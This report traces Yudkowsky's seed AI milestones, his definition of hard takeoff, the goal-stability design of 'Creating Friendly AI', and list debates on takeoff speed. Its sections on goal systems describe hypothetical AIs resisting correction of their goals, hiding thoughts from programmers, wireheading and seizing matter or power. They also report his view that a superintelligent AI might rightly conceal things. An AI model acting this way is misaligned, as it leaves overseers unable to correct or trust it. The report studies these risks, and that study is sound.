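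The later milestones would gradually transfer that thinking to the AI. Yudkowsky's example was the symbol "three billiard balls". Programmers would first write it by hand, using a remembered example and an operation that matches things one to one. If each ball in view pairs with one in the example and none is left over, there are three. They would work up to "three sets of four billiard balls" and then to a handwritten symbol for "number". They would then delete the symbol for three and try to get the AI to form it again, at first with choreography and then by itself, in a simulated world where the idea was obvious and useful. The hardest step would be for the AI to form the concept of number without help.

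Thoughts would develop in parallel, from fixed patterns with a few blanks to free combinations. The AI would also learn to go from one thought to the next. Once it could produce real sequences of thoughts, Yudkowsky expected roughly the following:

| Symbols available | How thoughts combine them | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, up to "three sets of four billiard balls" | A few patterns with blanks | The AI can learn tic-tac-toe, on his optimistic guess |
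| The same | Enough patterns for simple plans | Thoughts replace many of the small routines written in Flare |
| Also a handwritten symbol for "number" | The same | Thoughts become slightly intelligent and adaptive |
| The same | Freely, like words in a sentence | Serious intelligence and occasional creativity |
| The AI forms "number" by itself | The same | Work begins on completing general intelligence and the drop into machine code |

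On his less optimistic guess, even tic-tac-toe would have to wait until the AI could form the symbol for three balls by itself.

In September 1998 Yudkowsky had called symbol formation the major gap in his design. He now had a series of tests for it, which was progress because a team could use them to tell how far it had got. But the tests didn't include a method for passing them, and he still expected the last one to be "extremely difficult".

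The list also left out memory, the senses, and how the AI would distinguish facts from suppositions and goals. Yudkowsky added that quite a few things had to happen before the first two milestones. When he wrote this, the institute had formally been developing Flare for thirteen days.

### Bottlenecks on the way

Yudkowsky had expected a long bottleneck since 1998, when he told Hanson that people would have to "add more computers and fiddle continuously with the code" before the AI found its big breakthrough. He described history the same way, as long periods of stability with sudden leaps between them. His examples were the rise of the Cro-Magnons, agriculture and cities, the printing press and the transistor. He thought people missed such leaps by looking at too short a period.

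The warning is fair, but almost any history looks sudden if someone picks out the leaps afterwards. The transistor was a breakthrough, and computing power then rose fairly steadily for decades. The examples show that important inventions happen, but not whether a self-improving AI would spend most of its time stuck or make gradual progress.

The 2001 milestones look gradual. There are sixteen, counting substeps, and Yudkowsky allowed for thoughts that were only "a little intelligent". He expected the AI to start using its intelligence on its own design before its general intelligence was complete, so the first two stages would overlap. This resembles Hanson's accumulation of small improvements more than an AI that stays at one level until people improve it. The sharp change would come later, if the AI reached a point where it could keep improving itself without people.

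### When programmers become teachers

Once the AI had dropped into machine code, Yudkowsky expected the remaining work to look "more like teaching and less like programming". People would tell it what they knew, answer its questions, and deliberately train its understanding of design, cognition and, "for lack of a better word", philosophy.

He thought this final stage would probably go faster than the earlier ones, even if it took more human effort in total. A programmer has to write a routine to make an AI notice a wasteful search, whereas a teacher can explain why the search is wasteful and the AI can apply the explanation to the rest of its code. An hour of teaching therefore produces a larger improvement than an hour of programming, because the AI does more of the work itself.

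The AI's ability would therefore gradually replace the programmers' help. An AI might do nine-tenths of the work on its next version and still stop making progress whenever the programmers stopped helping. If the remaining tenth consisted of ideas it couldn't produce, making it faster would only mean that it needed their help again sooner.

The transfer would also make the AI harder for people to inspect or repair, because it would have written its own machine code. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the structure of its Friendliness complete by then, and preferably much sooner.

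### What he meant by a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky didn't count self-modification by itself as a hard takeoff. He defined a hard takeoff as the AI having begun a climb that meets two conditions:

1. It "does not require significant additional human input".
2. It doesn't halt until the AI has surpassed human intelligence by a significant margin.

The definition sets no time limit, whereas Vinge had used "hard" and "soft" for fast and slow takeoffs. An AI that took ten years to surpass people without their help would meet both of Yudkowsky's conditions, but one that took a week and needed constant advice would not. He still expected the process to be fast, but that is a separate claim, because showing that people will become unnecessary doesn't show how long the AI will take afterwards.

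He gave three answers to the question of when a hard takeoff would begin, depending on the purpose of the question:

- To be truly conservative, one should assume that human-style intelligence arrives only in the third stage, after a great deal of work.
- For planning Friendly AI, one should assume that a hard takeoff could conceivably begin in the second stage, or even the first.
- Without either constraint, he thought it likely that takeoff would begin after the AI had human-style intelligence but well before it was as capable as a human.

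Yudkowsky worried about an early takeoff because he knew how to do many things that "should be *sufficient*" for one, but didn't know which were necessary. An AI has advantages people lack, so it might manage without some of the abilities people need in order to think. The programmers therefore couldn't leave out one part of the design and assume that the AI was safe until they added it.

This is a good argument for taking precautions early, because a precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. It is much weaker as an argument that a hard takeoff is likely. That conclusion depended on Yudkowsky's claim that the things he knew how to do were sufficient, and nobody had built them. An AI's advantages might make up for a missing ability, but the AI might also be very fast at everything else and still lack the ability it needs.

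### From "self-enhancement" to "recursive self-improvement"

Yudkowsky gradually adopted the term that later became standard for this loop. In September 1998, he gave *Coding a Transhuman AI* the alternative title "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences" and included a section on "self-enhancement and domino enhancement". In May 2000, he was writing about "self-improving" and "self-modifying" AI.

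The earliest dated use of "recursive self-improvement" found for this report is in the institute's April 2001 announcement, which the Foresight Institute posted, though earlier uses may exist. The announcement defines seed AI as "AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky had already applied "recursive" to the self-improvement loop in November 1996, when he wrote about a "recursive Moore's Law".

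In June 2001, Yudkowsky still used the older term "recursive self-enhancement" in *Creating Friendly AI*. The closest phrase in the milestones message two months later is "self-improvement curve". By 2002, "recursive self-improvement" was in the abstract of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.

Adding "recursive" narrows "self-improvement" to gains that lead to further gains. The distinction is useful because many things improve themselves. In 1998 Yudkowsky had to answer the objection that cultures are "as 'self-enhancing' as you like", since adults can change what they teach the young.

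By 2015 the phrase had become a technical term, abbreviated RSI. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) defined recursively self-improving software, surveyed the types of self-improving software, and analysed the limits that computation places on the process.

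## "Creating Friendly AI" (2001): keeping goals through self-modification

Good had wanted the first ultraintelligent machine to serve people, but he hadn't explained why that aim should survive when the machine designed its successor. The problem is more serious for a seed AI, which rewrites itself and can therefore change its own goals. In 1998 Yudkowsky had let the machine choose its purpose. In *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Singularity Institute released as version 1.0 on 15 June 2001, he wanted the machine to be benevolent and to stay that way.

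Yudkowsky thought that locking an AI's goals so it couldn't edit them would probably work in the AI's early stages. Lenat had done something like this with Eurisko. But a mature seed AI can change any byte of memory it can see, including the lock. Yudkowsky therefore rejected every solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such solutions "will fail utterly in the long term". He also thought it safest to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

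Yudkowsky separated the content of Friendliness, meaning the right decision in each case, from the ability to learn that content and the structure that makes an AI want to learn it. He considered only the structure unique to Friendly AI, because any intelligent machine has to be able to learn. He provisionally based the content on volition, or what each person wants. A Friendly AI shouldn't cause anyone pain, death or alteration without their consent, and it should try to fulfil people's requests. On this view, death might be wrong only when the person doesn't want to die.

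### Why an AI would refuse to change its goals

A supergoal is something the AI wants for itself, while a subgoal is something it wants only because it leads to a supergoal. Spelled out, Yudkowsky's central argument has four steps:

1. The AI chooses between actions by predicting how well each would fulfil its present supergoals.
2. Rewriting its own supergoals is an action, so the AI judges it in the same way.
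3. An AI with different supergoals would probably act differently, and so do less for the present ones.
4. The AI therefore has a reason to reject the change.

A parent can reason the same way about a pill that would make them perfectly content and indifferent to their children. They make the choice before taking the pill, while they still care about their children.

Yudkowsky used retaliation as an example because he thought it was easy to follow, though he didn't want a Friendly AI to hit anyone. In the example, an AI has worked out that hitting back sometimes deters attackers. As long as retaliation is a subgoal, the AI does it only when it expects the result to serve its supergoals. Turning retaliation into an instinct or a new supergoal would save a step, which he estimated at about a millisecond, but the altered AI would also hit back when this did harm. Because the unaltered AI makes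 the decision and would count that harm in full, it would almost certainly keep retaliation as a subgoal.

The argument explains why goals persist, good or bad. An AI whose only supergoal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, would refuse to become Friendly for the same reason that a Friendly AI would refuse to become a theorem prover. Yudkowsky stated the consequence: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

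### Foresight, wireheading and accumulated errors

This argument works only if the AI can foresee what a change will do, its goals refer to the world rather than to a record in its own memory, and its mistakes don't accumulate.

Yudkowsky illustrated foresight by comparing opening a bottle of Coke with dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window. People know at once to check the pavement before dropping the refrigerator. An AI, however Friendly, might drop it on someone if it gave both actions the same fraction of a second's thought. He proposed quick checks to flag large or irreversible actions, followed by a much more thorough prediction for the flagged ones. Any change that explicitly refers to the goal system would automatically count as risky, and an AI too stupid to predict the result shouldn't make it.

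These checks catch direct edits to the goals, but they might miss edits elsewhere in the AI that could change what the goals mean in practice, such as an edit to the part that recognises people. Yudkowsky considered a related failure, in which an AI damages its whole memory through a million small decisions, none big enough to trigger a check. He expected any AI capable of harming a human to have solved this problem already, but acknowledged that this wasn't a cautious assumption.

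The requirement that goals refer to the world concerns "wireheading", a term that suggests a person with a wire in the brain's pleasure centre. An early case in software was the Eurisko heuristic that claimed credit for other rules' discoveries. Yudkowsky often heard the objection that every AI would end up wireheading. According to this objection, if a counter goes up whenever the AI achieves a goal, the AI will come to care only about the counter and will eventually use up whole solar systems to store a bigger number.

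He replied that if indicators always replace goals, the process wouldn't stop at the counter. The AI's belief about the counter is also an indicator, so the AI should be satisfied with just believing that the number was enormous. His better reply, which follows from the central argument, is that an AI imagining its future self with a huge counter would judge that future by its present goals. If the goal is to help people, and the future AI is too busy counting to help anyone, the present AI would regard this as a malfunction that it should prevent.

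This reply works for an AI that starts with the right goal and sees the change coming. But by the same argument, an AI that has valued the counter from the beginning would try to keep valuing it. Yudkowsky also conceded that a random fault was more likely to make an AI value something inside its own mind than, say, a particular tadpole in a puddle.

Even a small risk of corrupting an AI's goals adds up over many rewrites. Suppose, as an invented example, that each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting them. The chance that the goals survive 1,000 rewrites is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance that they survive 10,000 is about one in 22,000.

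The AI can protect its goals from these corruptions by repairing them, but not by refusing them, because it didn't choose them. If it finds and undoes 99% of them before the next rewrite, the effective risk falls to 0.001% per rewrite, and the goals survive 1,000 rewrites about 99% of the time.

Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to repair itself, and compared this to an AI recovering a lost sorting algorithm. If someone replaces a fast algorithm with a slow one and deletes every memory of the original, an AI that wants to think efficiently will eventually write a fast one again. Similarly, an AI that wants to be Friendly should restore a missing safeguard because it understands what the safeguard was for. He concluded that a subgoal the AI couldn't have produced by itself is unstable.

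But the AI will only repair a corruption that it recognises as a fault. If the corruption also changes what the AI counts as a fault, the AI will defend its new goals just as it defended the old ones. Most of the remaining design is meant to prevent this.

### Subgoals with no value of their own

Friendliness is the only supergoal in Yudkowsky's design. Everything else is desirable only to the extent that the AI expects it to lead to Friendliness. In one of his examples, an action has a desirability of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to that action has 83% of its desirability, or 12.29. If the action's desirability later drops to 10.06, the event's drops to 8.35.

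Self-improvement works the same way. The AI wants to become more intelligent because it predicts that a more capable Friendly AI will help people more. If it predicts that an upgrade will produce an AI that isn't Friendly, that upgrade loses its value.

Yudkowsky used this structure to answer a common disaster story, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis and it kills everyone by turning the solar system into computers. If solving the problem is a subgoal of helping the person who asked, killing that person defeats the purpose. The danger comes when programmers make the solution a supergoal, perhaps because they think this will make the AI more obedient. The programmers value the solution because people want to know it, but they give the AI only the instruction to find it.

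Some people worried that an AI this single-minded would lack curiosity, since most exploration leads nowhere. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers could tell it that exploration rarely succeeds but is very valuable when it does. Suppose they tell the AI that exploring produces a discovery once in a thousand tries, and it gives this claim a probability of 98%. After 1,694 failures in a row, it would still be 90% confident in the claim, and its confidence would fall to 10% only after 6,086. The AI can therefore explore as persistently as a curious person without wanting to explore for its own sake.

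Habits are harder to control, because a habit is a way to avoid thinking. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who asks an AI for the time every evening between six and seven o'clock for eight weeks. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "six-thirteen" out of habit. He thought people would see plenty of harmless mistakes like this before a dangerous one, and that a more intelligent AI would make fewer. But he wrote that a habit could cause a real catastrophe in decisions that change the goal system, so the AI should always consider those decisions consciously.

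### Goals the AI can be wrong about

If the programmers make a mistake in the AI's goals, the central argument implies that the AI will protect the mistake. Yudkowsky recognized this problem and included "preserving the current supergoal content" in a list of subgoals that arise under many different supergoals and that a Friendly AI should avoid.

He answered with "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its supergoals as a description of Friendliness that may be inaccurate. In the words of the Alignment Forum's later summary, also called *Creating Friendly AI*, the current supergoals are not "correct by definition". The AI still has a stable aim, which is to do what is actually Friendly, and the text in its goal system is its best guess so far at what that is.

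Suppose the programmers write "prevent all human deaths" when they mean only the deaths that people don't want. A terminally ill patient then asks to die, and the programmers try to correct the goal. If the AI takes the original wording as a definition, it will resist, since the corrected version would prevent fewer deaths. If it takes the wording as a guess about what is Friendly, the correction is information it needs.

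Yudkowsky worked out how an AI should treat programmers' statements, using the example "curiosity leads to discoveries". The AI at first gives this a probability of 10%. It then considers 100,000 possible worlds:

- The statement is true in 10,000 worlds, and the programmers say so in 9,000 of them.
- It is false in 90,000 worlds, and the programmers mistakenly say it is true in only nine of them.

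When the AI hears the statement, it must be in one of 9,009 worlds. The statement is true in 9,000 of these, so its probability rises from 10% to 99.9%. The size of the increase depends mostly on how rarely the programmers would make the statement if it were false. If they made it falsely in 1,000 worlds instead of nine, the probability would rise only to 90%.

Programmers therefore shouldn't exaggerate. If they label statements "99% certain" and one in five turns out to be wrong, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. Yudkowsky also noted an "unfortunate circularity", since the AI's belief that its programmers are reliable comes partly from the programmers themselves. The AI can test their reliability, he wrote, but if it already had good reason to think everything they said was worthless, no reassurance from them would help.

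The AI can test a claim about curiosity by being curious and counting its discoveries, but it has no similar test for a claim about what is right. In 1998 Yudkowsky had complained that people cannot observe the value of a choice. In the new design, the programmers' statements take the place of such observations. But these statements show only what the programmers believe, so they are good evidence about Friendliness only if the programmers' moral thinking is at least roughly right.

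### Knowing where the goals came from

Treating the programmers' statements as evidence protects the AI from some wrong goals, but a bug could damage the part that weighs the evidence. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to understand that its whole design, including that part, came from people who make mistakes. He called this "causal validity semantics".

On this view, a line of code is evidence that a programmer thought the AI should have that line. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers who write a craving for ice cream into the code should have no more success than if they told the AI that it ought to crave ice cream, because the code gives it no further reason to do so.

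Suppose a programmer intends the AI to value honesty, but a typo reverses the sign and makes it value deception. An AI that treats its code as the final authority will start to deceive people, but one that considers the causes of its goals will trace this goal back to the programmer's intention, the reasoning behind it, and the typo. It has no reason to preserve the typo, so it can restore what the programmer meant.

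In June 2002 Yudkowsky sketched a conversation to show what an AI with this ability should be able to do. A programmer asks the AI, Aileen, to consider several cases in which someone builds the goal system wrongly, then asks whether it has noticed that each of those programmers is horrified by the result. Aileen has noticed, and the horror is useful evidence because it shows that the finished system differs from what the person was trying to make. In another message that month, he summarized the core idea as "Be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built."

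Yudkowsky reconciled preserving the AI's goals with revising them by having a Friendly AI protect the truth and validity of its goal system rather than the system's current contents. For example, it rejects a change caused by a cosmic ray but accepts one caused by a better argument.

The AI has to use its present standards to tell a better argument from a persuasive bad one. Yudkowsky accepted that some circularity might be unavoidable, and wrote that the goal system "needs to survive its own judgement". An AI with slightly wrong standards might gradually improve them, as people do when they notice that two of their principles conflict. But if its standards were wrong enough, it could examine itself carefully and still approve of what it found.

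The Alignment Forum's summary also lists when each safeguard becomes necessary. The AI needs external reference as soon as it can resist changes to its supergoals or think of protecting them. It needs causal validity by the time it can conceive of a philosophical crisis that could do harm, such as discovering that its whole morality rests on an error.

### The sources of human morality

"The best possible programmer" is a useful standard only if the AI has some idea of what makes one programmer's morality better than another's. Yudkowsky thought it could learn this from the way people choose moral beliefs. As they grow up, they come to prefer beliefs that are consistent, fit the facts, avoid circular logic and show no obvious bias. He called the influences that form a morality "shapers" and wanted the AI to learn these as well as people's moral conclusions.

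Yudkowsky imagined a planet where Dexters and Sinisters fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both groups value human life and so want fewer accidents, but each believes that its own rule prevents more of them. An AI that copied the opinions of Dexter programmers would keep everyone on the right even if this killed more people, while an AI that had learned why they held those opinions would use the accident figures to decide which side was safer.

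The programmers' motives matter too. Suppose a programmer teaches the AI that moral decisions shouldn't favour the person making them, then secretly adds a goal that favours her own family. If she is ashamed of that goal, it conflicts with the standards she taught, and the AI has reason to discount it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to agree with an idealised, altruistic version of its programmers, even if the real programmers disagreed.

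Moral disputes are easier to resolve when everyone secretly wants the same thing, but two people might be consistent, well informed and unbiased and still disagree about whether animals matter as much as humans. The summary on the Alignment Forum describes the ideal as a single answer on which everything converges, and allows for a "sufficiently" convergent one if that isn't possible. Yudkowsky's emphasis on volition would settle some of the remaining disputes by letting people decide for themselves, but it can't settle who counts as a person or what to do when two people want incompatible things. He later updated the theory's description of Friendliness in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004).

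### Rules for an AI that may be mistaken

A young AI would need some protection before it could understand all this. Yudkowsky proposed "injunctions", rules that apply even when breaking them looks like a good idea. Some people follow such a rule by always leaving early for the airport. Arriving half an hour late can mean losing the ticket and the whole day, which is much worse than waiting an extra half an hour. The rule is therefore worthwhile over many trips, even if it seems pointless on most of them.

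Yudkowsky defined an "ethical injunction" as a rule with no exceptions, because an AI that decides to break it is more likely to be wrong than right. His main example was that the AI should never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. Suppose a young AI is right only once in every hundred times it concludes that it should deceive them. Reaching that conclusion is then strong evidence that something has gone wrong with the AI. Because the AI can see this in advance, it has good reason to support a safeguard that will stop it from acting on the conclusion later.

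The programmers could, for example, record a readable version of the AI's thoughts on storage it can't alter. If the AI decided to conceal something, the decision would be on record before the concealment began. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would agree to this as readily as to precautions for another new and untested AI, since it would have no special loyalty to itself.

Yudkowsky also thought the rule should eventually stop applying, because he could think of cases where he would want a vastly superhuman AI to hide something from him. In March 1999 he had opposed letting an AI even imagine such exceptions, but by 2001 he thought it was "probably safe" to let the AI ignore the rule once it was much more intelligent than people. He reasoned that people overestimate themselves because doing so helped their ancestors, and that an AI wouldn't share that bias.

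An AI without vanity can still make a bad estimate. A young AI would have very little experience measuring intelligence above the human level, and the size of the safety margin would depend on how wrong its estimate might be.

### Designing for a hard takeoff

In the paper, Yudkowsky described a hard takeoff as "weeks or hours to superintelligence" and a slow one as taking months or years to pass the human level. The definition he gave two months later, in his message on milestones, included no time limit.

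He planned for a hard takeoff partly because caution means different things to a forecaster and an engineer. The people who finance a toll bridge should assume that half as many drivers as expected will use it. The people who build it should assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. The paper applies this distinction to AI:

| Question | A forecaster's cautious assumption | A designer's cautious assumption |
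|---|---|---|
| How fast is the takeoff? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| When can the AI start to improve itself? | Near human intelligence | Before it has general intelligence |
| How much power does it have? | It needs people's cooperation to survive | It has its own nanotechnology |
| Can people correct a mistake? | They can switch off the first version | The first version must make no irreversible mistake |

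Yudkowsky also argued that an AI controlling a city's traffic could endanger a few million people, while a superintelligence could endanger everyone. With a world population of about six billion, a 0.1% chance of everyone dying is equivalent to about six million expected deaths. He didn't make all his decisions by such arithmetic, but he thought it showed why an unlikely takeoff could deserve more preparation than a traffic system that was certain to be built. He actually considered a very fast takeoff the most likely outcome.

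A takeoff might begin while the AI was still too immature to understand its own safeguards. For this case, Yudkowsky suggested that programmers attach explanations in ordinary language with a note saying "In case of Singularity, break glass." A young AI couldn't use them, but if it suddenly became much more intelligent, it could read what the programmers had been trying to achieve. He also pointed out that an AI can be more patient than people, who take risks to keep up with their rivals. It could put off a dangerous action for weeks or years until it was intelligent enough to judge the consequences.

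A note can help only if the AI wants to know what its programmers intended, so that desire, the most basic part of the design, has to be in place before the emergency. Yudkowsky admitted that if the first system to take off was stupid enough, perhaps no programming or training could give it goals that would last.

### Why he didn't expect a rebellion

Fiction had taught people to expect machines to resent their masters. Yudkowsky thought this made them worry about "exactly the wrong things".

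A person punched in the nose gets angry without having to think about it. A young AI might conclude only that it should move away. To invent revenge, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker saw it as an enemy, and that hitting back would make future attacks less likely. Human anger is a complex adaptation that evolved because it helped people's ancestors. Yudkowsky saw no reason for anything so complicated to appear in source code by itself.

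He argued the same about selfishness. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so evolved minds care especially about the individual they belong to. An AI that never had this concern would have nothing to suppress, but he thought people wrongly imagine an unselfish AI as a person suppressing it, and so expect it to resurface. Such an AI would look after its own hardware because the hardware is useful for achieving its goals.

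Even artificial evolution wouldn't necessarily produce human motives. Yudkowsky expected that if programmers bred AIs by selecting the best chess players, the resulting AI would protect its pawns but have no instinct to protect its own memory, since nothing in the contest threatened its memory.

Human politics also rewards people who sincerely overestimate themselves. Yudkowsky imagined four equally able candidates for chief of a tribe. One admits that he wants the privileges, one modestly promises to do as well as anyone else, and one falsely claims to be the best, a lie her neighbours may notice. The fourth mistakenly believes he is far better than his rivals, so he can make the grandest promises without lying. People descended from such winners find it natural to think that power would be safe in their hands, but an AI would have no such ancestors.

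Yudkowsky also didn't want to rely on treating the AI well so that it would treat people well in return. Reciprocity works between rough equals, because each can help or hurt the other. A superintelligence would no longer need anything from people, so it would have to care about them unconditionally.

These arguments suggest that an AI is unlikely to hate people, but it could still harm them. Yudkowsky pointed out that some subgoals serve almost any supergoal, among them survival, greater intelligence and control of more matter. An AI whose only goal was to solve equations might convert people's bodies into computer parts, without any hostility, because it had a use for the atoms. The case against expecting human motives therefore affects where effort should go. Restraints might help against a resentful AI, but they do little to correct one that has the wrong goals.

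### Objections to the design

*SIAI critique*, a response to the Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI, attacks the theory of intelligence behind them. It argues that Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities based on evidence, is important, but that a mind also needs reinforcement learning, in which rewards and punishments gradually change its behaviour. In the paper's view, reinforcement learning is needed to solve the "credit assignment problem" of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a result.

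Yudkowsky tried to show that Bayesian reasoning could let an AI learn from failure without feeling pain or frustration. He described an AI that wants to hear a loud noise and has noticed that flashes of lightning come before thunder. It thinks there is an 80% chance that flashes cause noise, so it flashes its computer monitor. If it were right, a noise would follow 95% of the time. When nothing happens, it lowers the probability to 17%, and after a second failure to 1%. It then gives up, because another attempt is no longer worth the small effort.

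That example has one action and one theory to test. In a chess game lost after sixty moves, thousands of combinations of moves might have caused the loss, and an AI can't calculate the probability of each. The dispute matters for safety because reward can make an AI value whatever has tended to accompany success. Yudkowsky pointed out that a system which spread value by association might come to value flashing its monitor even though no noise followed. The whole design depends on keeping subgoals from acquiring a value of their own, which will be hard if intelligence does require learning of this kind.

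A different objection is that programmers can't prepare for mistakes they haven't thought of. When a correspondent asked in 2002 which assumptions the theory depended on, Yudkowsky answered that he had been trying to create a strategy that would "*always* work" against any problem he could imagine, but that doesn't cover problems he couldn't imagine.

Yudkowsky's best answer in the paper was the "wisdom tournament", a test in which the AI works out how it would have behaved without some of its knowledge or safeguards. For example, it might set aside what it knows about handling a particular philosophical problem and check whether its general principles would still have led to a Friendly decision. If not, it would look for a better general principle, because a rule for that one problem wouldn't help with the next unexpected one. This tests the right ability, but a realistic test might require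 a simulated AI that actually wants to do harm, and Yudkowsky wasn't sure how to contain it. He suggested letting the real AI watch every thought of the simulated one and stop it if it tried to influence the outside world.

Some critics also doubted that a truly Friendly AI would acquire the enormous power Yudkowsky expected it to have. He replied that people distrust power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI could have complete physical control and use it only to prevent people from harming one another. This would be a good outcome if he was right about the AI's motives, but if he was wrong, nobody would have enough power to correct the mistake.

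### A tenth of the work

In February 2002 Simon McClenahan suggested that Friendliness and self-improvement were separate applications that programmers could add on top of a general AI. Yudkowsky replied that a seed AI needed all three. He guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort, and self-improvement and Friendliness 10% each.

Yudkowsky's low figure for Friendliness is easier to understand given how he had divided the problem. *Creating Friendly AI* says that teaching an AI what is Friendly is probably harder than making it want to learn. But he assigned much of that difficulty to general intelligence, since an AI clever enough to be dangerous must already be good at learning. The estimate therefore assumes that the skills an AI uses to learn about physics or programming will also work for morality. If the AI needs a different way to tell right answers from wrong ones,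 the extra work belongs to Friendliness, and its share could be much larger than a tenth.

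## Objections to hard takeoff on the Extropians and SL4 lists, 1999 to 2001

While Yudkowsky was designing safeguards for an AI that might become superintelligent within weeks or hours, other members of the Extropians and SL4 lists kept asking why it should happen so fast. Their objections were shorter and more scattered than Hanson's in 1998. Most came from people who thought superhuman AI was possible but doubted a particular step in Yudkowsky's account of how it would arrive.

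### Can a program judge its own improvements?

In early June 1999, Yudkowsky had told Emlyn O'Regan that a seed AI needed no artificial world, because it had code. O'Regan (1999) returned to the question on 30 June in *Seed AI*. He agreed that the AI's own code had to be the core of its environment. But an AI needs some definition of "optimal" to optimise itself, and he thought that definition had to come from outside the code. Optimising code to make it better at optimising code had "an unfortunately circular and empty feel to it". He preferred a minimal simulated world that could expand until it connected to the Internet.

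Yudkowsky replied that this sounds circular only if optimising is a single skill. In his design, several modules did it together, including one for causal analysis and one for combining parts into new designs. The AI could measure how well each module handled its share of a problem. He also cited Eurisko, whose heuristics improved one another. For example, applying "examine nearby cases" to "investigate extreme cases" gives "investigate cases close to extremes", a new rule that might be useful.

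This answers the charge that self-improvement must be empty, but Yudkowsky gave two reasons that don't fit together well. He wrote that Eurisko had avoided the problem because its heuristics also worked on many other tasks. He then wrote that a seed AI wouldn't need other tasks, because the subproblems of improving itself were varied enough. Eurisko supports only the first claim. Its simulated battles, its circuits and Lenat's regular reviews all gave it the kind of outside standard O'Regan asked for.

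In November 1999 Rob Harris called seed AI "analogous with the evolution of life itself". He was mainly arguing that a machine does only what people build it to do, so it wouldn't turn into humanity's enemy, but the comparison also bears on takeoff speed. Evolution tries variations without understanding them, and it took billions of years to produce people. If a seed AI had to work the same way, there would be little reason to expect a takeoff within hours.

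Yudkowsky replied with his definition of a seed AI, in which the program understands its own source code. Harris said he had seen the term on a philosophy list about eight months earlier and had taken it for a flashy name for artificial life. He asked, "How are you going to make a program 'understand'?" Yudkowsky answered by linking to *Coding a Transhuman AI* and naming its section on representing, noticing, understanding and inventing.

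Harris had asked how to make a program understand, but that section deals more with what understanding should accomplish. Understanding was also the only difference between Yudkowsky's proposal and the one Harris had in mind, so the link led him back to the premise he was questioning. People who liked the idea also continued to compare it with life. In July 2001 J. R. Molloy wrote that recursively self-improving AI seemed to parallel living organisms, "at first glance, anyway".

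### Breeding an AI

Eugene Leitl thought an explosion might happen through evolution. On 1 May 2001 he argued that hardware was improving much faster than the software people wrote for it, so a growing share of the world's computing power was going to waste. He expected that sooner or later somebody would find a Darwinian method that used the hardware far better and would breed an AI with it. If the AI got loose on the network, he thought, people would soon lose control and might die as "a simple side effect of the new ecology's metabolism".

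Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher in computational neuroscience, spotted "a hidden assumption" in this, that software would improve suddenly. He agreed that hardware was ahead, but thought software could catch up gradually. At the time, it was cheaper to buy faster computers than to fix slow programs. If Moore's law slowed for a while, companies would have a strong incentive to use their hardware better, and the gap would narrow without a sudden jump.

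Leitl admitted the assumption and defended it with an argument about artificial evolution, in which a mutation function decides which changes to try. A good mutation function tries changes that are likely to help instead of altering bits at random. Leitl thought that once someone had spent enough computing time evolving the mutation function itself, it would "suddenly start becoming much better".

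Suppose one random change in a million improves a design, but a better mutation function produces an improvement once in a thousand tries. Evolution then goes a thousand times faster. If the same function is also better at improving mutation functions, the next gain comes sooner, and so on. This loop resembles Yudkowsky's, but it doesn't require anything that understands the design.

Sandberg had tried to evolve mutation functions and found it very hard. He suspected that a good mutation function depends on the problem, and that there are no good ones for arbitrary, complex and ill-defined problems. For example, a function that finds improvements to circuits a thousand times faster may be no better than chance at improving itself, in which case the gain would be large but happen only once. He added that evolution was great for specialised modules, but that joining them was the hard part and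 didn't evolve easily. He also saw no evidence that a lot of computing power would produce smarter behaviour without better algorithms.

Leitl's mechanism was a real answer to Sandberg's first message, but Sandberg's experience was a good reason to doubt it. Leitl had also described how he might be wrong. If the "lunatic fringe" of researchers produced impressive results early, everyone would rush to copy them and put the unused hardware to use, which would prevent the explosion.

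In October 2000 Leitl urged Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's director, to reconsider whether they would end up with what they were trying to build, especially if they used evolutionary algorithms. Atkins replied that they had no plans to use such methods.

Yudkowsky thought that enough hardware could replace insight. In August 2001 he wrote that anyone who wanted to create an AI without knowing what they were doing would probably need substantially more hardware than a human mind. He doubted that he or Leitl would need a week to make the Moon intelligent if it were made of "computronium", matter organised to compute as efficiently as possible. In one version, with a trillion evolving individuals that each had millions of times a brain's computing power, he expected "a sudden, sharp snap" from stupidity to superintelligence. He therefore predicted the same kind of jump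 whether or not the AI's creators understood what they were doing, although he had contrasted the two cases when he answered Harris.

### A takeoff or no effect at all

The longest dispute over speed began on 24 May 2001 in a thread called "making microsingularities". Yudkowsky wrote that a "significant faction" thought the idea of a slow Singularity was silly. He expected the world's last hunter-gatherers to become transhuman on the same day he did.

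In 2001, Spike Jones asked what would happen if somebody built a seed AI that year. He assumed that existing computers would be too weak for anything but a slow Singularity. Yudkowsky replied that either the hardware would be sufficient for a hard takeoff, superintelligence and nanotechnology, or the AI would just "hum around" and have no significant effect on society. As in 1998, he thought the Internet had enough computing power.

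These possibilities leave out the one Jones was asking about. An AI might write useful software and earn its owners enough money to buy more computers each year. It could change society a great deal while improving only as fast as its owners could afford new hardware. Two days later Yudkowsky said he had excluded this case because any AI capable of producing a slow Singularity would already be beyond the threshold for a hard takeoff. But the others wanted to know whether there was such a threshold, and where it lay.

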